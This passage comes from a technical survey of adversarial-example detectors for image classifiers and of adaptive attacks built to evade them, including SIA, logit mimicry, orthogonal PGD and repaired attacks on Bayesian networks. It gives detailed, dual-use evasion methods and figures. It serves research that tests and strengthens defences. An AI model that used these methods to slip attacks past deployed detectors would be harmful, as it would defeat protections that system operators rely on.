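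The first term uses natural images that the network assigns to the attacker's target classes. The weight γ sets how much effort goes into evasion.

An early version of the attack matched features only at the penultimate layer. SAMMD, which tests features from that layer, detected 1% of batches of 100 inputs, but tests on most earlier layers still detected 80% to 100%. Matching features at every layer solved this problem. The table shows the effect of γ for a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10.

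| γ | Attack success rate | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At γ = 32, SAMMD flagged attacked batches about as often as it is allowed to flag clean ones, and evading it lowered the attacker's success rate by 3 percentage points. The drop was small partly because SIA could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, while a standard attack already succeeded almost every time at 0.02. SIA also took longer, at 10 minutes per 1,000 images compared with 1.5.

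An older attack by Sabour and colleagues, which copies the internal features of a chosen image, is effective against detectors that examine one input at a time. But when Kaya and colleagues applied it to whole batches, tests at most layers still detected more than 60% of them, because the attacked images did not together resemble a natural sample, even though each resembled some natural image. SIA has more freedom because it does not make an attacked image copy a single chosen image. In one case, it altered a picture of a candle so that the network classified it as a bow tie. The nearest natural image was an orange at the 7th layer, a lampshade at the 12th and a bow tie only at the 17th.

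The same attacked images also evaded four published single-input detectors that SIA had not been adapted to. The figures below are false-positive rates when each detector catches 95% of attacks, so a false-positive rate of 95% is no better than chance.

| Detector | What it checks | Standard attack | SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | Density of penultimate features | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | Likelihood of features within each class | 34% | 92% |
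| The odds are odd | Stability of logits under added noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours at every layer | 83% | 90% |

JTLA had performed poorly against the standard attack too, so its result says little about SIA.

Kaya and colleagues also used SIA to hide changes in the data that had nothing to do with misclassification. One detector always flagged a change from 100 photographs of Boeing 737s to 100 of Boeing 747s. After SIA altered the 747s, it never flagged the change, even with 300. A test for snow in photographs detected it in every batch of 100 before SIA, but in no batch of 300 afterwards. ReAct, an OOD detector, had a 19% false-positive rate (at 95% true positives) when separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. SIA raised this to 95%, with a pixel budget of only 0.01.

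SIA does not make the distributions identical. SAMMD detected 78% of batches when it was given 2,000 attacked images, half for tuning its kernel and half for testing. The attack is also weaker without access to the target network. Images made for one ResNet-50 fooled another only 46% of the time, and the best single-layer test detected 84% of batches of 100 images.

Evasion was also harder against an adversarially trained network. SIA succeeded on 42% of images, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.07 increased these figures to 82% and 46%. A standard attack with the same 42% success rate was detected every time, so SIA still helped the attacker evade detection.

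These results count against the cost claim for ordinary networks, at least when the attacker knows the network and the budget is not tight. They also don't support the manifold claim. SIA matches features and limits the pixels only through the budget, so an image can pass without looking more natural than one from a standard attack.

### USAD and the spread of features

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD is poorly suited to small batches because it responds mainly to shifts in average features. Their detector combines two other statistics.

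**Variance discrepancy** compares how widely the features spread within each set. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity of pairs in the set, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. In the earlier example, {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} both have a spread of 0.55, so the variance discrepancy is zero although MMD² is 0.86. The sets {0, 1, 2} and {1, 1, 1} show the reverse. Their variance discrepancy is 0.30, but their estimated MMD² is −0.03. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero.)

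**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** measures how features change under noise. USAD adds random noise to each input 200 times, records how the features vary together, and uses MMD to compare these patterns between the two sets. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of attacked inputs to change more, because these inputs tend to lie near decision boundaries.

USAD weights the two statistics according to how they vary on clean data and applies a permutation test to the result. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, it detected every batch of 10 attacked images, while SAMMD detected 29% and the best of three tests that combine several kernels detected 75%. Smaller changes were harder to detect, and at 1/255 USAD detected about 80% of batches of 50 images under a five-step attack.

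Zhou and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks. One was a gradient attack that raised the classification loss while lowering the detector's statistic, and the other was based on Carlini and Wagner's method.

| Attack and batch size | Variance alone | Covariance alone | USAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-adaptive, 10 images | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Adaptive gradient, 10 images | 19% | 39% | 82% |
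| Adaptive gradient, 50 images | 61% | 91% | 100% |
| Adaptive Carlini–Wagner, 50 images | not given | 42% | 45% |

The variance statistic was the stronger of the two until an attack targeted it. USAD performed well against the first adaptive attack but missed more than half the batches from the second. That attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.072, less than a tenth of the 0.87 that a budget of 4/255 allows. As with the tests on raw digits in 2017, an attack that makes smaller changes is harder to detect.

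The second attack may also understate what an attacker can do, because it used one fixed weight for evasion, whereas Kaya and colleagues searched a wide range of weights before choosing 32. These figures are also detection rates alone, without matching attack success rates, so they do not show how much evasion reduced the attack's success.

Any two-sample test can flag a harmless change in the data. Zhou and colleagues checked USAD's statistics for this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs in the same ten classes. Against a CIFAR-10 reference set, the variance statistic flagged 9.8% of batches of 50 and the covariance statistic 7.8%, somewhat above the intended 5%. Both flagged every batch from a non-adaptive attack at 4/255. With thresholds raised so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, the two statistics still detected 99.9% and 99.6% of attacked batches, respectively.

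This is encouraging for a system that must tolerate gradual changes in its inputs. But CIFAR-10.1 closely imitates the original dataset, and the attack was not designed to resemble a benign shift. Snow or blur would be a harder test, since earlier batch tests easily detected both.

### Preserving more of the data's statistics

Particle physicists face a related problem without an attacker. They train classifiers on simulated collisions and check the simulation against real data, usually by comparing the distribution of each feature and the linear correlations between pairs of features. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, asked how wrong a classifier could be on data that pass these checks.

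CONSERVAttack sets no limit on how much an individual event can change. For each feature of an event, it generates candidate changes in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. It then picks the candidate that minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities computed over the whole dataset, the distance between the old and new feature distributions and the relative change in the correlation matrix. It can also skip a change that would make either quantity too large.

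On a task with 30 features, separating Higgs boson events from background, the attack changed the classifier's answer for 89% of events on average. On a task with 87 features, separating jets from top quarks and W bosons, it changed 67.5%. The attack preserved the statistics only approximately. The correlation matrix changed by up to about 20% in the Higgs runs, and the researchers judged the match by eye, without a formal test.

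They then required the attack to preserve distance correlation, which also captures non-linear dependence between two features. This takes so much computation that they could use only 1,000 test events. Small samples themselves make the attack harder, because each altered event has more effect on the overall statistics, so they ran the linear version on the same number of events for comparison. The stricter requirement substantially reduced the share of changed answers, but many attacks still succeeded.

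With more features, an attacker can spread the changes more thinly. In a toy problem with only two features, the attack changed 35% of answers and visibly distorted the feature distributions.

Even the stricter version of the attack preserves only single features and pairs of features. A neural network trained on a large set to recognise Higgs events attacked with the linear version reduced the share that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection to between 5% and 8%. With much less training data it caught fewer, but it separated attacked from clean events about equally well for both versions of the attack. The attacks had evidently left traces in combinations of features that neither requirement covered. But they were not designed to evade this network, so its success does not show that those traces are hard to remove.

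### From a flagged batch to a single input

A flagged batch may contain any number of adversarial inputs, or none if the data have changed for a reason other than an attack, and a batch that passes may still contain some. With a batch of one, the test can only check whether that input is more unusual than the reference inputs, as a single-input detector does. Grosse and colleagues tried this and other simple outlier tests, and found that many could not handle high-dimensional data with good confidence.

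Tramèr's equivalence between robust detection and robust classification applies to decisions about single inputs, so it does not rule out a strong batch test. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that could trigger closer checks or human review. They also show how to split its score into contributions from each input, which reviewers can use to decide which inputs to examine first. However, the guarantee on false positives applies only to the batch.

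Video is a more natural setting for these tests because one clip contains many frames. When Zhou and colleagues compared 40-frame clips from 65 attacked videos with clean clips of the same class, they detected 81.5% of the attacks with no false positives.

Most of the results above assume that every input in the batch is attacked, but on a busy system an attacker's inputs arrive among ordinary ones. If a share η of the batch is attacked, the difference that USAD's statistics measure shrinks roughly in proportion to η. The number of samples needed grows as 1/η², so halving the attacked share requires about four times as many samples. The table shows USAD's detection rate for a non-adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

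| Share of batch attacked | 100 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 27% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

The larger batches help so little partly because the reference set stayed at 100 images. With n reference inputs and m incoming ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which is always less than n. Increasing m from 100 to 1,000 raises it only from 50 to 91. A defender can collect more clean images, but the effective sample size needed still grows as 1/η². If 20 effective samples were enough for a fully attacked batch, a batch with 1% attacked inputs would need about 200,000.

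Single-input detectors also work poorly when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are attacked, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly rejects about 50 clean inputs. But an attacker can evade a batch test by sending attacks less often, without changing the attacked images. This slows down an attacker who needs thousands of successes but hardly affects one who needs a single success.

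## Attacks built to pass detectors that score one input at a time

An attacker can more easily evade a batch test by sending attacks infrequently, but this doesn't help against a detector that scores each input separately, because each attacked image has to pass on its own. Most published detectors score inputs separately, and since 2017 researchers have repeatedly built attacks to get past them.

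### The detectors of 2017

Besides the batch test, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine other detectors. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector, so the attack is non-adaptive.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

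Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ),

where Z_t is the logit for t and Z_other is the highest logit among the other classes. The second term falls as t catches up and stops falling once t leads by κ. From then on, the search only makes the change smaller. The attack finds the constant c, which balances the two terms, by trial. To evade a detector as well, the attacker modifies the second term or adds a third.

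A search that can keep enlarging the change to an input will nearly always succeed eventually, so the distortion, the average L2 size of the change, is more informative than the success rate.

| Detector | Dataset | Distortion without detector | Distortion when evading it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
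| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network reading internal features | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detectors in the first two rows are neural networks trained to recognise attacked images. They caught at least 98% of non-adaptive attacks on MNIST, but evading them took only 10% to 13% more distortion. To evade the detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", and ran their usual attack towards one of the ten real classes. On CIFAR-10 these detectors performed poorly even against non-adaptive attacks, and catching 70% of those attacks meant rejecting 40% of ordinary images.

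Another detector used principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the data vary along them. Attacked MNIST digits differed from natural ones mainly in the last components, where natural digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image, where pixels are almost always exactly zero because MNIST digits sit in the centre. The attack had made some border pixels slightly positive, so these images had clearly left the data manifold. But attacks that left the last components alone still worked, and on CIFAR-10 attacked and natural images did not differ in this way.

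### Kernel density and dropout

The kernel density detector compares an image's features in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the label the classifier predicted for it. Its score is the average of exp(−d²/σ²) over those training images, where d is the distance to each one, and a low score is suspicious. With σ = 1, an image at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from three training images scores 0.39, while one at distances of 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.01.

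On CIFAR-10, 80% of non-adaptive adversarial images scored as more likely than the originals, probably because the detector compares each adversarial image with training images of its new class, and the attack pushes the features towards that class. The detector did catch non-adaptive attacks on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it there in two phases. They first found an ordinary adversarial image, then modified it using a penalty that disappeared only when the density exceeded the median for training images, so the final images scored as more typical than half of the training data.

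Evading the detector raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. Secrecy would not have helped the defender much, because an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with the same distortion.

The dropout detector runs the network 30 times with different units switched off and adds up the variances of the outputs. It caught 75% of non-adaptive attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack again used an extra "adversarial" class, and the detector still caught 60% of the images, so it would have appeared to offer real protection if they had stopped there.

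They found that the attack had failed because no single value of c could balance the variance against the logits. The detector computes its variance from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during a search, while logits change much less. They therefore removed the variance from the objective. They fixed a set of dropout patterns and required every resulting network to output the target label. If all the networks agree, the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on a network without a detector, but the changes were still invisible.

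Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken. To evade it, an image must fool many random versions of a network, much like an image made to fool a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, such transferable images need about four times the usual distortion, with or without a detector.

### When extra distortion becomes lost success

In these experiments, evading the detector required more distortion but hardly reduced the attacks' success, because distortion had no limit. When distortion is limited, as in the earlier linear example, needing the same extra amount can make an attack impossible.

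Whether the dropout detector makes the attacker's task harder therefore depends on the budget. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so the average distortion of 1.1 would fit within it if the attacker spread the change evenly. The same detector would help a great deal if the defender could rule out all changes larger than 0.5. Detector networks could help much less in this way, because the table shows only small increases for them.

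### Copying the logits of ordinary images

Later detectors examined how a prediction responds to noise. The detector from "The odds are odd", which SIA also evaded, compares an image's logits before and after adding random noise. Suppose an image of a 7, attacked so that it is classified as a 1, has a logit of 8 for "1" and 2 for "7", and that with noise the averages become 5 and 6. The lead of "1" over "7" has fallen by 7, from 6 to −1, whereas a genuine 1 would keep most of its lead. The detector rejects an image if the predicted class's lead over any other class falls too far, and it can use the class that gained most as a guess at the true label. "The odds are odd" reported catching 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate.

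Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* why standard attacks fail this test. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily undoes it. An attack that maximises the classifier's loss goes far past the boundary and gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead, which noise then reduces. Making the attack resistant to noise does not remove this abnormal lead. The attacker needs an image whose confidence score and stability under noise both match those of an ordinary image.

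One way to find such an image is to make its logits match those of ordinary images, which Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) call logit mimicry in *Are Odds Really Odd?* For each class, they averaged the logits of the images that the classifier assigned to that class, once without noise and once with noise. They then altered an image so that its clean and noisy logits matched the two averages for the target class. The table shows the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, with a budget of 8/255, for the three largest of the four noise levels they tested. Every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

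| Attack | Noise test | Neural network trained on the same logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-adaptive | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Trained to withstand noise | 49–88% | 82–94% |
| Logit mimicry | 0–2.2% | 0.1–1.6% |

The middle row shows the adaptive attack that the detector's developers proposed. Both detectors look fairly strong against that attack. But mimicry images passed more often than ordinary images, 5% of which the detectors reject at this threshold. This is probably because the mimicry attack targets the average logits of a class, while the logits of ordinary images are scattered around that average.

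Hosseini and colleagues also tried training a detector on mimicry images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attack targeted the new detector as well. They then alternated between attacking and retraining, and the final detector still caught only 2.9%. They conclude that no detector can rely on logits, but they tested only one ordinarily trained network and detectors with two small hidden layers.

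Tramèr and colleagues reached the same result more simply, by copying the logits of a single ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 10% to 17% of these attacks, depending on its settings, and none once the attack also averaged over noise. The researchers expect logit copying to work poorly against an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are much harder to match. SIA also worked less well against such a network.

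### Weak adaptive tests

By 2020 most new defences came with an adaptive test. To check whether those tests were any good, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, only some of them detectors. Almost all had already been tested adaptively, but better attacks reduced the accuracy of every one.

A detector by Hu and colleagues rejects an image if adding noise changes the prediction, which catches attacks that stop near the decision boundary. It also rejects an image if changing its label takes too many gradient steps, which catches attacks that go too far past the boundary. To test the detector, Hu and colleagues combined four loss terms into one objective, but gradient search could not satisfy all four at once.

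Tramèr and colleagues instead drew a straight line from the original image to an adversarial image classified with very high confidence. Points just past the decision boundary fail the noise check, and points near the far end fail the other check. A binary search between them usually finds a point that passes both. The attack never computes the detector's gradients. It reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

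Another of the thirteen defenses protects speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues produced the transcript they wanted and passed the check every time. Evasion again took slightly more distortion. The median largest change to the sound signal rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

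They warn against reusing these attacks as standard tests, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Two goals competing for one budget

Many adaptive attacks add the detector's score, weighted by λ, to the classifier's loss. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain how this can make a detector look stronger than it is. If λ is too large, the search ends with an image far below the detector's threshold but still classified correctly. If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier with needlessly high confidence and the detector rejects it. They call this perturbation waste, because part of the perturbation budget goes to a goal the attack has already met. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and a value that works at the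 end of the search may be wrong at the beginning.

Their first remedy works on one goal at a time. If the classifier does not yet output the target label, the next step improves only the classifier term. Otherwise, it improves only the detector term. This selective attack needs no λ, but the two kinds of step can undo each other.

Suppose each step has length 1, and a step that gains 1 unit on the label loses 0.8 on the detector, and vice versa. After one step of each kind, the attacker has gained only 0.2 on both. The orthogonal attack removes from each step the part that affects the other goal. In this example, a full-length step in the remaining direction gains 0.6 on one goal and loses nothing on the other, so a pair of steps gains 0.6 on both. (The 0.6 is sin θ from the earlier linear model, with an angle of 37° between the direction that changes the label and the direction that raises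 the detector's score.)

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on three detectors that nobody had broken before. They tested only the orthogonal attack on a fourth, which uses SPAM features and is slow to run. The table gives joint success rates at a 5% false-positive rate for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. For the three detectors tested with both attacks, it gives the higher rate.

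| Detector | What it looks for | Success first reported, budget 0.01 | New attack, 0.01 | New attack, 0.031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | Traces of weaknesses planted by the defender | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity in the network's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second, transformed network | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
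| SPAM features | Unusual relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At the larger budget, about 8/255, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time, so evading the detectors did not lower their success rate. Even a defender who rejected half of all ordinary images would have let through between 62% and 98% of the attacks. The effect of evasion at the smaller budget is less certain. The 83% success rate against Dense Layer Analysis could reflect a real reduction from evasion, or it could be close to what a targeted attack achieves at that budget without any detector.

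For the SPAM features, Bryniarski and colleagues trained their own neural network instead of using the published ensemble of classifiers, so the result is more direct evidence against the features than against the complete detector.

The orthogonal step did not always help. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time and the simpler selective attack 83%. A researcher who had tried only the orthogonal version would have thought the detector much more robust than it was. Weighted sums can also work well if the attacker finds a suitable weight, as in Gursoy and Mansard's attack on their own detector.

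### Why near-exact Bayesian networks had seemed robust

Bayesian neural networks have better theoretical support as detectors than most of the designs above, and some early experiments were encouraging. In Gal and Smith's tests on Manifold MNIST, an attack on a near-exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) network changed its answers only slightly more often than random noise did. Other researchers reported 97% accuracy under attack on MNIST, but Feng and colleagues repaired the attack code and reduced that accuracy to 2.2%. Much of the difference comes from how an attack handles a model that averages many networks.

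Let p_i be the probability that network i gives to the true label. The model answers with the average of these probabilities, so the attacker needs to lower that average. The gradient of −log(average p) is a weighted average of the separate networks' loss gradients, in which network i has the weight

p_i / Σ p.

The code behind the 97% figure instead averaged the gradients of the separate networks equally. In a two-class network that gives the true label probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit has size 1 − p. If two networks give the true label 90% and 1%, their gradients have sizes 0.1 and 0.99. With equal weights, the second network contributes about ten times as much to the attack's direction as the first, even though the attack has already fooled it. With the correct weights of 0.989 and 0.011, the first contributes about nine times as much as the second. Gal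 and Smith used the gradient of one randomly drawn network at each step, which on average is equivalent to equal weighting but adds noise.

Two further errors weakened the earlier attacks. The code applied softmax twice, once in the model and again in the attack software. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, which flattens the differences the attack needs to follow. Very large logits also caused the zero gradients mentioned earlier, so Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while searching, then tested the images on the original network. With these repairs, the accuracy of a Bayesian network that needs less computation fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%.

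They did not re-examine Manifold MNIST, where Gal and Smith used simpler images and smaller budgets, so part of Gal and Smith's result could be real.

Smith and Gal's experiment on cats and dogs had a different problem. The code added noise to images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and then clipped the values at 1, which removed most of the picture. The resulting images were nearly identical, and the network's uncertainty on them was very low. The detector accepted these images and rejected both the clean and the attacked ones, so its detection curve overstated how well it worked.

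Feng and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between Bayesian and ordinary networks under properly designed attacks. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, three Bayesian methods kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, and an ordinary network kept 4.7%. Feng and colleagues chose a two-stage adaptive attack after finding it stronger than one that optimized a weighted sum of the two goals. Bryniarski and colleagues' account of wasted perturbation would explain why the two-stage attack was stronger.

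### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Researchers most often recommend Bayesian uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar kinds of input, and Feng and colleagues attacked this task too. They mixed ordinary test images with an equal number from another dataset and slightly altered the unfamiliar ones to lower the network's uncertainty. These images had no label to change, so the attack targeted only the detector. In the scores below, as in their earlier experiments, 87.5% is perfect, 50% is random and 12.5% is the worst possible.

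| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Network | No attack | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits / clothing | HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| Clothing / digits | HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Function-space variational inference | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack had almost no effect, while the 40-step attack made the networks more certain about nearly every house number than about the images they were trained to recognise. The HMC networks did better, but still slightly worse than chance. These networks had only about 100,000 parameters, so nobody knows whether a large near-exact network would hold up better.

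Arce and colleagues developed a more general attack on Bayesian predictions. It can target either the whole predictive distribution or a single average, such as the expected prediction, and it needs only random samples from the model's predictions. They tested it on a small network trained on MNIST digits, using images of letters as unfamiliar inputs. A change with an L2 norm of 0.5 nearly eliminated the difference in predictive entropy between digits and letters.

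Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. An attacker can disrupt the system by raising entropy, which makes the detector reject ordinary inputs, but has to lower entropy to get a wrong answer accepted. The experiment did not require the images to be misclassified digits, so it measures how easily an attacker can move the score, not how often an attack both evades the detector and causes a misclassification.

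One of their simpler experiments was more encouraging for defenders. It used a linear regression with two input variables and only ten data points, where the model's uncertainty grows with distance from the data. An attack could not fully quadruple the predictive variance at a point among the training data, because it would have had to move the point well outside them. The uncertainty score in that model depends on position relative to the data, so an attacker cannot change one without changing the other. The image network did not show this dependence, at least within the small changes tested.

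### Detectors that kept some of their strength

One detector in Tramèr and colleagues' study, designed by Yin and colleagues, partly withstood attack. It uses a separate network for each class, trained on attacked images so that the network for "1", for example, gives a low score to an altered picture of any other digit. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the network for that label can reject the input. The other version chooses the class whose network gives the highest score, but rejects the input if that score is too low.

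Yin and colleagues had tested the first version with an attack that fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of all the wrong classes. Only the score of the predicted class matters, so most of this effort was wasted. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, their attack lowered the first version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the second version's from 55% to 37%.

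Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered these figures by only about one more point, which suggests that they are close to the true values. The 37% figure is also unsurprising under Tramèr's reduction, since it implies a classifier with only 37% robust accuracy at 4/255. But the same study notes that ordinary adversarial training does better without any detector. The remaining strength probably came from training on attacks, and there is no sign that it depended on attacked images lying off the manifold.

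In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) propose training on a distribution of possible attacks. Adversarial training against a single worst-case attack is a limiting case of this method. They report that the method can protect against kinds of attack absent from training.

They also describe a defence that is applied after training and rejects no inputs. It estimates which clean image the received image probably came from. Suppose only two training images are plausible, a 7 that the assumed attacker would turn into the received image with probability 0.02 and a 1 with probability 0.005. The defence then averages the model's predictions for the two, with a weight of 80% on the 7 and 20% on the 1. In its simplest form, it requires storing the entire training set and having these probabilities, which nobody can compute directly for most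 step-by-step attacks. It also depends on a model of the attacker, and an adaptive attacker can choose a method after seeing that model.

A third approach trains the classifier without attacked images. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) studies residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. For each block, the detector records the size of the correction and one number describing its direction. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) uses these measurements from all the blocks to separate clean from attacked images.

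Karkar and colleagues also train the classifier to move the features as little as possible. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this makes similar clean images follow similar paths. The guarantee is weaker for inputs outside the data distribution. They assume adversarial images lie there, so they expect those images to follow more unusual paths. They report that the detector compares well with others on the attacks used to train it and on new ones.

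The theorem supports the detector less than it may seem to. It limits how differently two images can move through the network, and this limit loosens in proportion to their distance from the data. Images farther from the data can therefore take unusual paths, but they need not. An attack with budget ε also ends within ε of the data, so the limit may loosen very little.

The random forest makes the simplest adaptive attack harder because it provides no gradient. But an attacker could bypass it with an input whose internal features match those of an ordinary image at every layer. If the features match closely, so do the corrections between them, and the forest receives nearly the same 100 numbers as it would for the ordinary image. The detector's protection would then depend on how hard it is to achieve that match within the budget.

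## Measured curves of attack success against detection

Researchers can measure how much evading a detector hinders an attack by running the same adaptive attack several times with a fixed distortion budget and changing λ, the weight it gives to passing the detector. Any hindrance then appears as a drop in the share of inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Carlini and Wagner instead measured the extra distortion.

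### TriScore at six weights

In October 2026, Gursoy and Mansard published a sweep of this kind against their own post-hoc detector, TriScore. It combines three scores:

- **Energy**, computed after subtracting the average logits of ordinary images.
- **A boundary score**, which estimates how far the network's internal features would have to move to erase the top class's lead. If the lead is 6 and shrinks by 2 per unit of movement, the distance is about 3. A short distance is suspicious.
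- **A consistency score**, which compares the predictions for the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy.

TriScore standardises each of its three scores on ordinary images, then gives the most weight to whichever score is most unusual for a given image. An attacker therefore has to keep all three scores ordinary at once.

Under non-adaptive attacks, TriScore had the best mean AUROC of 16 detectors on all four ImageNet classifiers tested. The means were only 62% to 72%, and its lead over the runner-up was always less than 2 points.

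For the adaptive test, Gursoy and Mansard attacked 2,000 images per classifier in 40 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. They set the threshold so that TriScore rejected 5% of ordinary images. The table shows joint success.

| Classifier | λ = 0 (non-adaptive) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
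| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Swin-T looks like the safest of the four classifiers under the non-adaptive attack, but it is the least safe at the attacker's best weight.

The 16.3% also depends heavily on the choice of non-adaptive attack. If nearly every attacked image fooled the classifier, TriScore must have caught about 84% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 80%. In the main comparison, TriScore's AUROC on Swin-T was at most 71% against each of ten attacks.

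Joint success falls at high weights because the attack hardly affects the classifier, not because the detector is strong. Before any attack, the four classifiers misread about 24%, 15%, 20% and 19% of the 2,000 images. Joint success at λ = 4 is almost the same, at 24%, 15%, 20% and 22%, so most of these "successes" were probably ordinary mistakes.

A simple model shows how this happens. Gursoy and Mansard rescale the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so λ = 1 weights the two goals equally. Suppose every step has length 1, and a step aimed only at one goal gains 1 unit on that goal and loses 0.2 on the other. A step at λ = 0.25 then gains 0.97 on the classifier and 0.05 on the detector. At λ = 1 it gains 0.63 on both, and at λ = 4 it gains 0.05 on the classifier and 0.97 on the detector. In the last case, 40 steps make about as much progress against the classifier as two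 steps of an ordinary attack. (The real attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the gradients change along the way, so the model explains the shape of the curve but not the exact weights.)

Small weights probably work so well because the conflict between changing the label and looking ordinary is temporary. At the start, the easiest way for an input to look ordinary is to become a more typical example of the correct class, which works against the attack. Once the label has changed, looking ordinary means becoming a more typical example of the wrong class, which is largely compatible with the attack.

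At the best weights, the attack made each classifier mislabel at least 99.7% of the images it had originally labelled correctly, and between 85% and 99% of them also passed the TriScore detector. The 85% was for ViT-B/16, the only one of the four classifiers where evading the detector might have made the attack much less successful. Joint success was at most 31% at λ = 2 and λ = 4, so someone who had tried only those weights might have wrongly concluded that evading TriScore takes away most of the attack's power.

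Even that shortfall may come from how the attack searched. Gursoy and Mansard ran it once per weight, without restarts, and simplified the boundary score's gradient by treating part of it as constant. They conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. At least 99% of the same attacked images also passed five simpler, standard detectors, including energy and top probability.

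### Estimating the frontier

A curve plotted against λ describes one attack. The quantity a defender needs is the best joint success that any attacker could reach at a given budget ε and threshold τ:

J(ε, τ) = share of inputs x for which some x′ has f(x′) ≠ y, D(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) ≤ τ.

This is the frontier between attack success and detection, and λ does not appear in it. A researcher can estimate it as follows:

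1. Fix a budget and attack each image many times, with different weights, random starts and methods. Orthogonal projected gradient descent, which needs no weight, can be one of them.
2. Record the detector's score for every image along the way that fools the classifier, including those from the middle of a run.
3. For each original image, keep the lowest of these scores.
4. For each threshold, count the originals whose lowest score is at or below it.
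5. Repeat for other budgets.

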